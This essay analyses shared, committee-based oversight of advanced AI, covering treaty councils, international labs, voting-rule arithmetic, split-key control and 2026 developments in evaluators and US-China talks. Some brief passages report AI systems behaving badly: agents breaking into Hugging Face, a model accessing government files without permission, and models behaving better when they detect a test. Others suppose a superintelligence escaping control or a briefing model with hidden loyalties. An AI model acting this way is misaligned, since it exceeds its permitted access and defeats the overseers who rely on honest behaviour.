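The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with a 2-of-2 committee, an Executive Council whose every action needs approval from both the United States and China. Either country could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical agency, which the council's members would fund. Other countries could join a debate if the council invited them, but they could not vote.

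The council would appoint the agency's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once. It could also dismiss the Director-General, but presumably only if both governments agreed. Beijing could therefore block the dismissal of a Director-General who favored it, although Washington could veto any of the official's decisions.

In an emergency, the Director-General could change the compute limits, the maximum size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research without prior approval. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. This seems like a good compromise, because one official could respond to a new training method within hours but could not make the changes permanent alone.

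The rules on force are much looser. Any country in the treaty could seize chips, sabotage a project or bomb a data center if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence. It would be expected to try sanctions first when there was time, to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and not to use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council works by consensus, either of its members could probably block a finding against itself.

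A single government could decide to bomb a suspicious building, although two would have to agree before inspectors could enter it. One government could act alone because waiting for agreement might give the violator time to finish. But the committee would not control bombing, the most dangerous power in the treaty.

In January 2025, in a follow-up to his essay on defensive technology, Vitalik Buterin described an emergency brake for AI hardware. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received a digital signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin suggested the brake as a fallback in case milder measures failed, and he thought it might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical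 time.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Each body would sign a message authorizing AI chips to run that week, and each chip would check the three signatures before continuing. The same message would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies would have to allow all the chips or stop all of them, and could not, for example, approve American chips and refuse Chinese ones.

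A corrupt committee member could use the brake to halt everyone, including its own country, but not to get ahead. However, the brake can't single out a violator, and a halt would also stop the chips that hospitals and banks use. The brake would also need tamper-resistant chips, which don't exist yet, and a government that made its own chips could leave out the component the brake relies on.

If the chips need all three signatures to run, any one body can halt them, even by accident. Suppose each body has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a dispute, a hack or a technical fault. The chance of three bodies getting through 52 weeks without a stoppage is 0.99^156, or about 21 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent nearly all of these accidents, but then a single worried body could no longer stop the chips.

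### Committees that build the AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would prohibit training runs above a set size everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, the same number the draft treaty later used. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs within each country, and member states would check each other's enforcement.

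MAGIC would first try to match existing systems with designs it could prove safe. It would then make its own systems more capable in small steps, and stop whenever it couldn't prove the latest one was safe. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and the threat of prison for leaks. The paper suggests putting the laboratory in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

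All countries could join, and they would share benefits such as new medicines. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that openness conflicts with security, and they suggest broad membership in the moratorium with much narrower participation in the most advanced research. Even scientists from member countries would see results only after a review. Such secrecy is reasonable if a leak could be catastrophic, but the few countries taking part in the research would know far more about it than the other members. Those other governments would lack the information they need to vote sensibly on whether the project should continue.

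Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) also proposes that MAGIC prevent anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally. One organization would then both hold the forbidden technology and enforce the ban, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic weapons. The plan includes democratic oversight, which would matter a great deal because nobody else would have a comparable AI system with which to resist MAGIC.

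In a 2023 essay on AI and catastrophic risk for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio instead proposed spreading the work across a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would fund the laboratories, which would study how to make AI safe and how to defend against dangerous systems. The laboratories would not need to vote on everything together. If one lost control of its AI, or its managers tried to misuse it, the others would have comparable AI to respond with.

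A network of laboratories protects better against a corrupt director than a single site does, but it is more vulnerable to theft because a model could leak from more places. If each laboratory had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak every year, a network of nine would have about a 17 percent chance of at least one. Hausenloy and colleagues considered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a variation on MAGIC, and accepted that it would be harder to secure and control.

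### Committees that vote with money

Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964, built the first global satellite communications network. Its members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, started with about 61 percent of the votes, but for important decisions it also needed at least 12.5 percent from other members.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They think the usual comparisons, with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, are misleading because people will probably use AGI mainly for business rather than for war or science. In the abstract, they call Intelsat a proof of concept for a multinational project to build a technology of commercial and strategic importance.

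In Forethought's version for AGI, a small group of democracies would found the project and ban leading-edge training outside it. Every country that contributed more than 1 percent of the funding would have a seat on the board. Votes would again depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent of them. The other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, and the United States would run the project from day to day. Forethought argues that this makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

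With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need almost 15 percentage points more from its partners, who could block it only if those holding about 70 percent of the remaining votes refused. A rule like that could restrain the United States on a few major questions, such as whether to train a much more powerful system. But running the project day to day might matter more than winning votes. Intelsat is better evidence that countries can own a technology together than that they can restrain whoever operates it, because Comsat could not use a satellite to overthrow its partners.

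Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance and safeguards against expropriation. People and institutions around the world could buy shares. Bostrom argues that this would be more inclusive and more practical than the alternatives, especially if AGI arrives too soon for a new international organization to be created.

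The shareholders would receive profits from AGI and vote on who runs the company. This would spread profits more widely than control, since one investor with 51 percent of the votes could outvote everyone else. Shareholders also lose money when a company stops selling its product, so they are poorly placed to decide when to halt it. And if the host government seized the company's computers, foreign shareholders could do little besides sue. The proposal is more useful for giving other countries a share of the benefits than for enforcing a ban.

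### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much can depend on a committee's voting rule. In the story, a leading American AI company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, and an employee leaks the news. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of ten company leaders and officials, who must decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

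The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue with quick fixes, and the AI eventually kills everybody. In the other, it votes 8 to 2 to slow down, and humanity survives, but the same small group ends up controlling a superintelligence. The scenario is fiction, so its outcomes aren't evidence of what would really happen. Still, if the committee had needed seven votes to continue, the 6-to-4 vote would have failed.

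Plan A, the group's later proposal for a deal between the United States and China, relies less on one committee. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would also spread power across more companies and countries. Several developers could therefore still check one another, but inspectors would have more projects to watch.

### Abuse and deadlock

A committee can fail by approving an action it should refuse or by refusing one it should approve. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a committee has five members. Each has a 10 percent chance of backing an abuse of power, such as bombing a country that has done nothing wrong, and a 20 percent chance of refusing a justified action. Assume for now that they decide independently.

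If each member has a chance *p* of voting yes, the chance that at least *k* of *n* do so is the sum of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that an abuse goes through is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00856

or about 0.9 percent. The table gives the results for every possible rule.

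| Votes needed | Abuse succeeds | Justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

If any member can act alone, the committee almost never misses a justified action, but it is more likely to allow abuse than a single official, who would back it 10 percent of the time. If everyone must agree, abuse is extremely unlikely, but two-thirds of justified actions are blocked. A simple majority does fairly well at both preventing abuse and allowing justified actions.

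The best voting rule depends on how harmful an abuse is compared with a deadlock. Suppose that abuses and justified actions come up equally often. Going from three required votes to four prevents abuse in 0.81 percent of cases but causes deadlock in another 20.5 percent, so it is worthwhile only if an abuse is more than 25 times as harmful as a deadlock. Going from four votes to five is worthwhile only if an abuse is more than 910 times as harmful. Requiring three votes would be sensible for sanctions on a company. Requiring five might be right for building a superintelligence, because a wrong approval could kill everyone, while a wrong refusal would cause delay.

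Under the same assumptions, the draft treaty's two-member council has a 1 percent chance of abuse and a 36 percent chance of deadlock. Adding a third member and requiring two votes would cut deadlock to about 10 percent and raise the chance of abuse to 2.8 percent. But the third member could then side with either China or the United States to overrule the other. Neither government is likely to sign such a treaty, so the council would probably keep its vetoes as it grew, and each new member would make deadlock more likely.

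These chances also apply only to a single proposal. If someone proposed an abuse once a year for 20 years, the 3-of-5 committee would have about a 16 percent chance of approving at least one, assuming each vote was independent of the others. A ban that has to last for decades therefore needs a safer committee than a two-year ban does.

### When one cause captures everyone

The members of a real committee are not independent. One government may have appointed several of them, they may all get their information from the same intelligence agency, or they may panic in the same crisis. An overseeing body is captured when an interest it was meant to check takes over the body or its members. Capture is much more dangerous when a single cause can capture every member at once.

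Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one cause makes all five members back the abuse. Otherwise they decide independently, as before. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of abuse becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.0284

or 2.8 percent, more than three times as high as before. Under a 5-of-5 rule, it rises from 0.001 percent to just over 2 percent. No voting rule can bring it below 2 percent, because a captured committee is unanimous.

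Adding members hardly helps. A committee of nine that needs five votes would have a 2.1 percent chance of approving the abuse. Halving the chance of common capture to 1 percent would help more, lowering the original five-member committee's chance of approving the abuse to 1.8 percent. So once a committee has a few members, making them independent matters more than adding others.

The *AI 2027* committee does badly by this standard. Its ten members are leaders of one company and officials of one administration, and they all worry about the same rival. The draft treaty's two governments are much more independent. It is hard to imagine anyone bribing or blackmailing both, and neither would knowingly help the other cheat. But they are much less independent when an abuse would benefit both, such as denying a third country the right to train the kinds of models they train themselves.

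MAGIC could have a hundred member governments and still be vulnerable, because they would all depend on reports from one laboratory. If the laboratory's director lied to them, adding more governments wouldn't help. A company with shareholders in every country but a single management has the same weakness.

Advanced AI creates a new way to capture a committee. Busy members will probably use AI to summarize evidence and recommend decisions. If they all use the same model, a hidden flaw or secret loyalty in it could mislead them all in the same direction. The danger is greatest when the committee oversees the same AI that writes its briefings. Members could reduce this risk by using models from different companies, keeping their own human experts, and getting at least part of their evidence from inspectors who don't report to the project.

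A single event that affects several members can also deadlock a committee. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, each would probably veto whatever the other proposed, and the draft treaty's council would stop working when the pressure to cheat was greatest.

Constitutions have traditionally dealt with capture by dividing power among different kinds of bodies. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the historian Polybius, who attributed the Roman Republic's stability to this division rather than to any special virtue among Romans. The consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others, so anyone who tried to seize control would meet opposition. For an AI ban, this might mean that intelligence agencies find violations, a court rules on the evidence, and elected governments decide on the response. A bribe or threat that works on a general may not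 work on a judge. Buterin's requirement for one signatory without military ties is a modest version of the same idea.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each take an action without the others' consent, the action becomes more likely than it should be. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article. This can happen even when everyone means well. If ten laboratories each judge whether a system is safe, some will overestimate its safety, and the most optimistic of them will release it.

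Suppose that releasing a system would do one unit of harm. Each laboratory independently estimates the effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and releases the system if it thinks the effect would be good. A single laboratory would wrongly release it about 16 percent of the time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one would release it is 58 percent, and with 25 it is almost 99 percent. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of release would be about 3 percent.

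Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to the race for superintelligence, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They add that if one state finds out how to align an AI and shares the method, the others are likely to adopt it. Letting anyone act alone is therefore useful for publishing safety techniques, but very dangerous for building a superintelligence.

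A mistaken halt usually wastes some time and money, while a mistaken decision to build could be impossible to reverse. A committee can account for this difference by making it easy to halt a project and hard to build one. It makes sense to let any one of five members order a halt, even though the most worried member then decides, because letting any one of them build would leave that decision to the most reckless.

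That still gives the worried member a lot of power. If any one member can halt a project for as long as it likes, the project can continue only if none of the five objects, which is in effect a 5-of-5 rule. A country could repeatedly halt its rivals' medical research, either out of sincere fear or to gain leverage in a negotiation about something else.

A time limit would help. For example, one member could stop a project for a week, but three would have to agree to stop it for longer. If each member has a 10 percent chance of wanting an unjustified halt, the project has a 41 percent chance of losing a week but only a 0.9 percent chance of losing more. The draft treaty's 30-day emergency changes work in much the same way, with one official acting first and two governments deciding whether to continue.

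Bombing a data center should be harder to authorize than other ways of halting a project, because an attack can't be undone and might start a war. Suppose ten countries can attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a harmless data center for a forbidden one. If any of them may act alone, as under the draft treaty, the chance of a wrongful attack is 9.6 percent. If a second country had to reach the same conclusion independently, the chance would fall to about 0.4 percent.

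Asking one other country would also be much faster than getting a whole council to agree, so it might fit within the time available. But that country has to form its opinion independently. In 2003 the governments that invaded Iraq shared some of the same bad intelligence, and their agreement made the case for war look stronger than it was.

### Whether the AI obeys the committee

A committee's vote has no effect unless someone carries it out. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centers, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law requiring DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA could refuse. On this view, a committee's legal authority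 would not stop the person who controls the superintelligence from ignoring its decisions.

This is a serious objection to any plan in which one country or company runs the AI and the others only vote on it. It applies to Forethought's version of Intelsat if the United States has physical control of the computers. But the essay assumes that the AI already obeys the head of the project and can defeat an army. Until then, outsiders can still shut the project down, so a committee that wants real control has to get it early.

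One way is to encrypt the model's files so that nobody can use them without the consent of several members. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret key so that any *k* of *n* people can recover it, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. For a 3-of-5 rule, the method uses a curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*^2

where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random numbers. Each member gets one point on the curve. If *s* is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the five members get the values 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92, for *x* from 1 to 5. Three points are enough to work out the whole curve, including its value at zero, which is the secret. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, each with a different secret. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.)

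With a key split this way, a thief who stole the files would also need three members' shares, and a director who wanted to run the model in secret would need three accomplices. Forethought's plan would similarly divide control over the model's files and the computing power, although day-to-day management would be American.

The protection is weakest once the members have agreed to use the model. A computer has to decrypt the model's files to run it, and anyone with full access to that computer could copy them. The key would have to stay inside secure hardware that even the data center's staff could not open. Members would also have to trust whoever made the hardware, since a hidden weakness could give the manufacturer the power the committee was supposed to share. Regular signatures like Buterin's could add some protection, because a copied model would still need chips, and the chips would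 stop if the members withheld their approval.

Split keys can stop one person from misusing an AI that obeys its users, but they wouldn't be much use against a superintelligence that tried to escape. It might persuade three members to release their shares, or find a flaw in the hardware that no human had noticed.

### Powers that restrain one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has spent much of his career on a similar problem between states. His book *Bounding Power* (reviewed in Inoguchi 2008) argues that people are insecure both when nobody restrains the violence of others and when a ruler is too powerful for anyone to restrain. His remedy is a system in which the parts restrain one another, which he calls *negarchy* to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. His main example is the early United States, where the states had a common government but kept their own militias.

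In a 2024 essay for *Isonomia Quarterly*, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this republican tradition to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote their view that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If that is right, nobody could safely own one, whether a dictator or an elected president, and an international agency that owned one would be just as hard to restrain. Republican constitutions try to prevent anyone from getting that kind of power.

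Mutual restraint is one answer to the claim that a ban needs an enforcer stronger than any violator. Together, the members could be much stronger than any company or small state, but no member would be strong enough to dominate the rest. As with mutual sabotage, no member would need a better AI than the others.

Sharing control through a committee works only if the members can actually restrain one another. If only the United States and China could stop a forbidden project, a committee of twenty countries would in practice be a committee of two, whatever its voting rules. The Netherlands could have more influence than many larger countries because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and a country that hosted large data centers could cut off their power. A country with no chips, chipmaking machines or important data centers could vote, but the others could ignore its vote.

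In the early United States, the states' ability to resist the federal government limited its power, but it also let eleven of them leave the Union and fight a civil war. An AI committee would face the same difficulty if one of its strongest members refused to accept a vote. The others could withhold machines, refuse to sign for its chips or sabotage its data centers, but they could not safely invade if it had nuclear weapons.

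## How shared control has worked in practice

No committee has yet enforced a ban on AI. But boards, trustees and outside evaluators have tried to restrain AI companies, and for 80 years the UN Security Council has decided whether to act against states. Their success has depended more on who controlled the staff, money and computers than on their formal powers.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained little else.

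OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that his company could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

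Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors did secure an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board. A fuller explanation at the start might have kept more of the staff on the directors' side, but directors who dismiss a popular founder can still lose most of the company's staff.

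In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and can take them to court. The attorneys general had an advantage over the board, because employees couldn't overturn a court order by threatening to move to Microsoft.

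OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft with about 27 percent. The Foundation can appoint and remove the business's directors. Its safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the release of a model. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the business after the restructuring, so one board is a weak check on the other. The committee can probably use its power more easily than the old board could, since few employees would resign over a delayed release.

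### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose some of the company's directors, and a majority of them within four years. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's trustees can't halt a training run, but they can choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. They were slow to use this power at first, appointing one director in May 2024 and another a year later. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic described as a failsafe. This is a sensible precaution against bad trustees, but it also gives investors a way to remove the trust's check on the company when it starts to cost them money.

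Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have opposed the company's managers on anything important, either because the trustees agreed with the managers or because they expected to lose. If the directors appointed by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and supply its computers, would be well placed to hire them.

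### The Security Council's veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Soviet Union and Russia have together cast more than 120 vetoes and the United States more than 80. Britain and France have cast none since 1989. These counts understate the veto's effect, because governments often don't propose a resolution they expect someone to veto.

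Permanent members use the veto to protect their allies as well as themselves. Russia vetoed about 16 draft resolutions on Syria in the decade after the civil war began in 2011. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza, and all 14 other members supported three of those.

A veto can also end monitoring. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on violations of the sanctions against North Korea, and the Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024, while the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons, thirteen members voted to renew the mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The panel closed a month later. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, which could replace much of the panel's research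 but had no UN mandate.

An AI ban that relied on the Council would have the same weakness, and it would be worse because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and could each veto action against themselves. The Council could act against a violator in almost any other country, as long as neither of the two was protecting it.

### Britain's access to American models

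Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that tests advanced AI, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own. The institute depends on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American.

Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organization outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells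 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The American government had a plausible reason, since it wanted to check that the models were secure before foreigners received them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But the policy let the American government decide whether another government could examine systems that might endanger that government's own citizens. The same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

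In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. It was already evaluating several, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

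Britain had lobbied hard and got what it wanted within weeks, so it did better than the OpenAI board. But Washington had granted this as a favor and could withdraw it at the next disagreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The one-page document recommends four layers of controls and audits, including an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press.

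The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements the writer used to negotiate for the U.S. committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, wording that nobody can prove a company has violated. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

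Still, journalists and legislators can hold the companies to the accord. When OpenAI let in outside assessors seven weeks later, it presented this as part of keeping its commitments under the accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most promising part of the accord, giving independent evaluators access inside the companies, predates the accord. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to let these evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

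Most outside testing used to happen just before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, points out that this danger arose long before there was a finished model to test. Evaluators also need to know how a company supervises its own use of a model, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo would benefit from more work of this kind, but its argument fits the Hugging Face attack.

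Embedded evaluators are now partly in place. Anthropic's first was Accenture, a consulting firm. In October a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, began receiving employee-like access and agreed to publish its findings, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organizations.

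OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators what it thinks each evaluation needs, including some of the resources its own researchers use. METR can set its own priorities, but its first alignment assessment can examine only one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Apollo has a team of six for four months.

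The publication rules are a reasonable attempt at compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

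None of these evaluators can stop a training run. They can warn the company and tell the public much of what they find, but the company decides what to do next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on those decisions.

### Talks between the United States and China

A ban shared by the United States and China would require them to exchange far more information than they do now. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

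An incident channel is harder to set up than a telephone line. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to do it. They might start with accidents, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which are easier to discuss than a training run that a government wants to keep secret.

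The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

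Three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. Bessent still says American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The talks could still make a ban easier later by giving officials each other's phone numbers and a shared definition of an incident. But the two countries are a very long way from letting each other's inspectors into data centers.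 Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Calls for an international body

Other governments are more interested in common rules. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. The same week, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

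By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who think countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union could act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. These countries would let companies sell AI in their combined markets only if the companies accepted independent audits and testing before release. LaForge and Orr hope for an agreed agenda by an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

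This plan has an advantage over the Security Council, because no great power can veto another country's rules for its own market. Companies that want to sell to hundreds of millions of people in Europe and over a billion in India have a strong reason to comply. But a company can train a model and use it internally without selling it. If the model were good enough at AI research or finance, the company might not need foreign customers. Restricting market access is therefore useful for raising safety standards, but it is a poor way to stop anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth more than the lost sales.

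### Four failures and their safeguards

A body deadlocks when a member uses its power to block decisions. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a safeguard against this. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia could not use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned in September.

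An AI treaty could use the same mechanism, for example by cutting off a suspected violator's chip imports unless the members voted to resume them. This would let any member start a sanction, and some would misuse that power. Countries might also ignore the sanctions, as Russia and China did when they refused to recognize the return of the sanctions on Iran.

Capture is a more immediate worry for the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence and not holding shares in the company. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion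 and that Goodfire turned it down.

A group of evaluators has proposed that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. Financial auditors used to do this. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board, funded by a fee on public companies, to inspect the auditors. A similar fee on AI companies would let evaluators earn a living without having to please any one company.

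An overseer can be honest and still depend on the party it oversees. Britain's institute needs the companies to hand over their models and the American government to let them, while OpenAI's assessors see only what OpenAI agrees to show them. One safeguard is a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might choose to pay the fine rather than give access.

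Shared control can also let the technology leak. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands used a joint company, Urenco, to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took the designs home to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco now supplies centrifuges to plants in other countries as "black boxes", so the host can run them without learning how they work.

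AI companies could do something similar by letting evaluators run experiments on a model on the company's own systems, without taking a copy. Anthropic cites the risk of leaks as a reason for not publishing everything, and has its evaluators publish their conclusions instead. But fear of leaks can become an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who fear dismissal will probably tell evaluators less.

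These safeguards partly conflict. The more tightly a company guards its secrets, the more its evaluators have to take on trust. Banning evaluators with business ties also shrinks the already small pool of candidates who understand the technology, since many of the best qualified have worked for the companies.

### The case for and against distributed oversight

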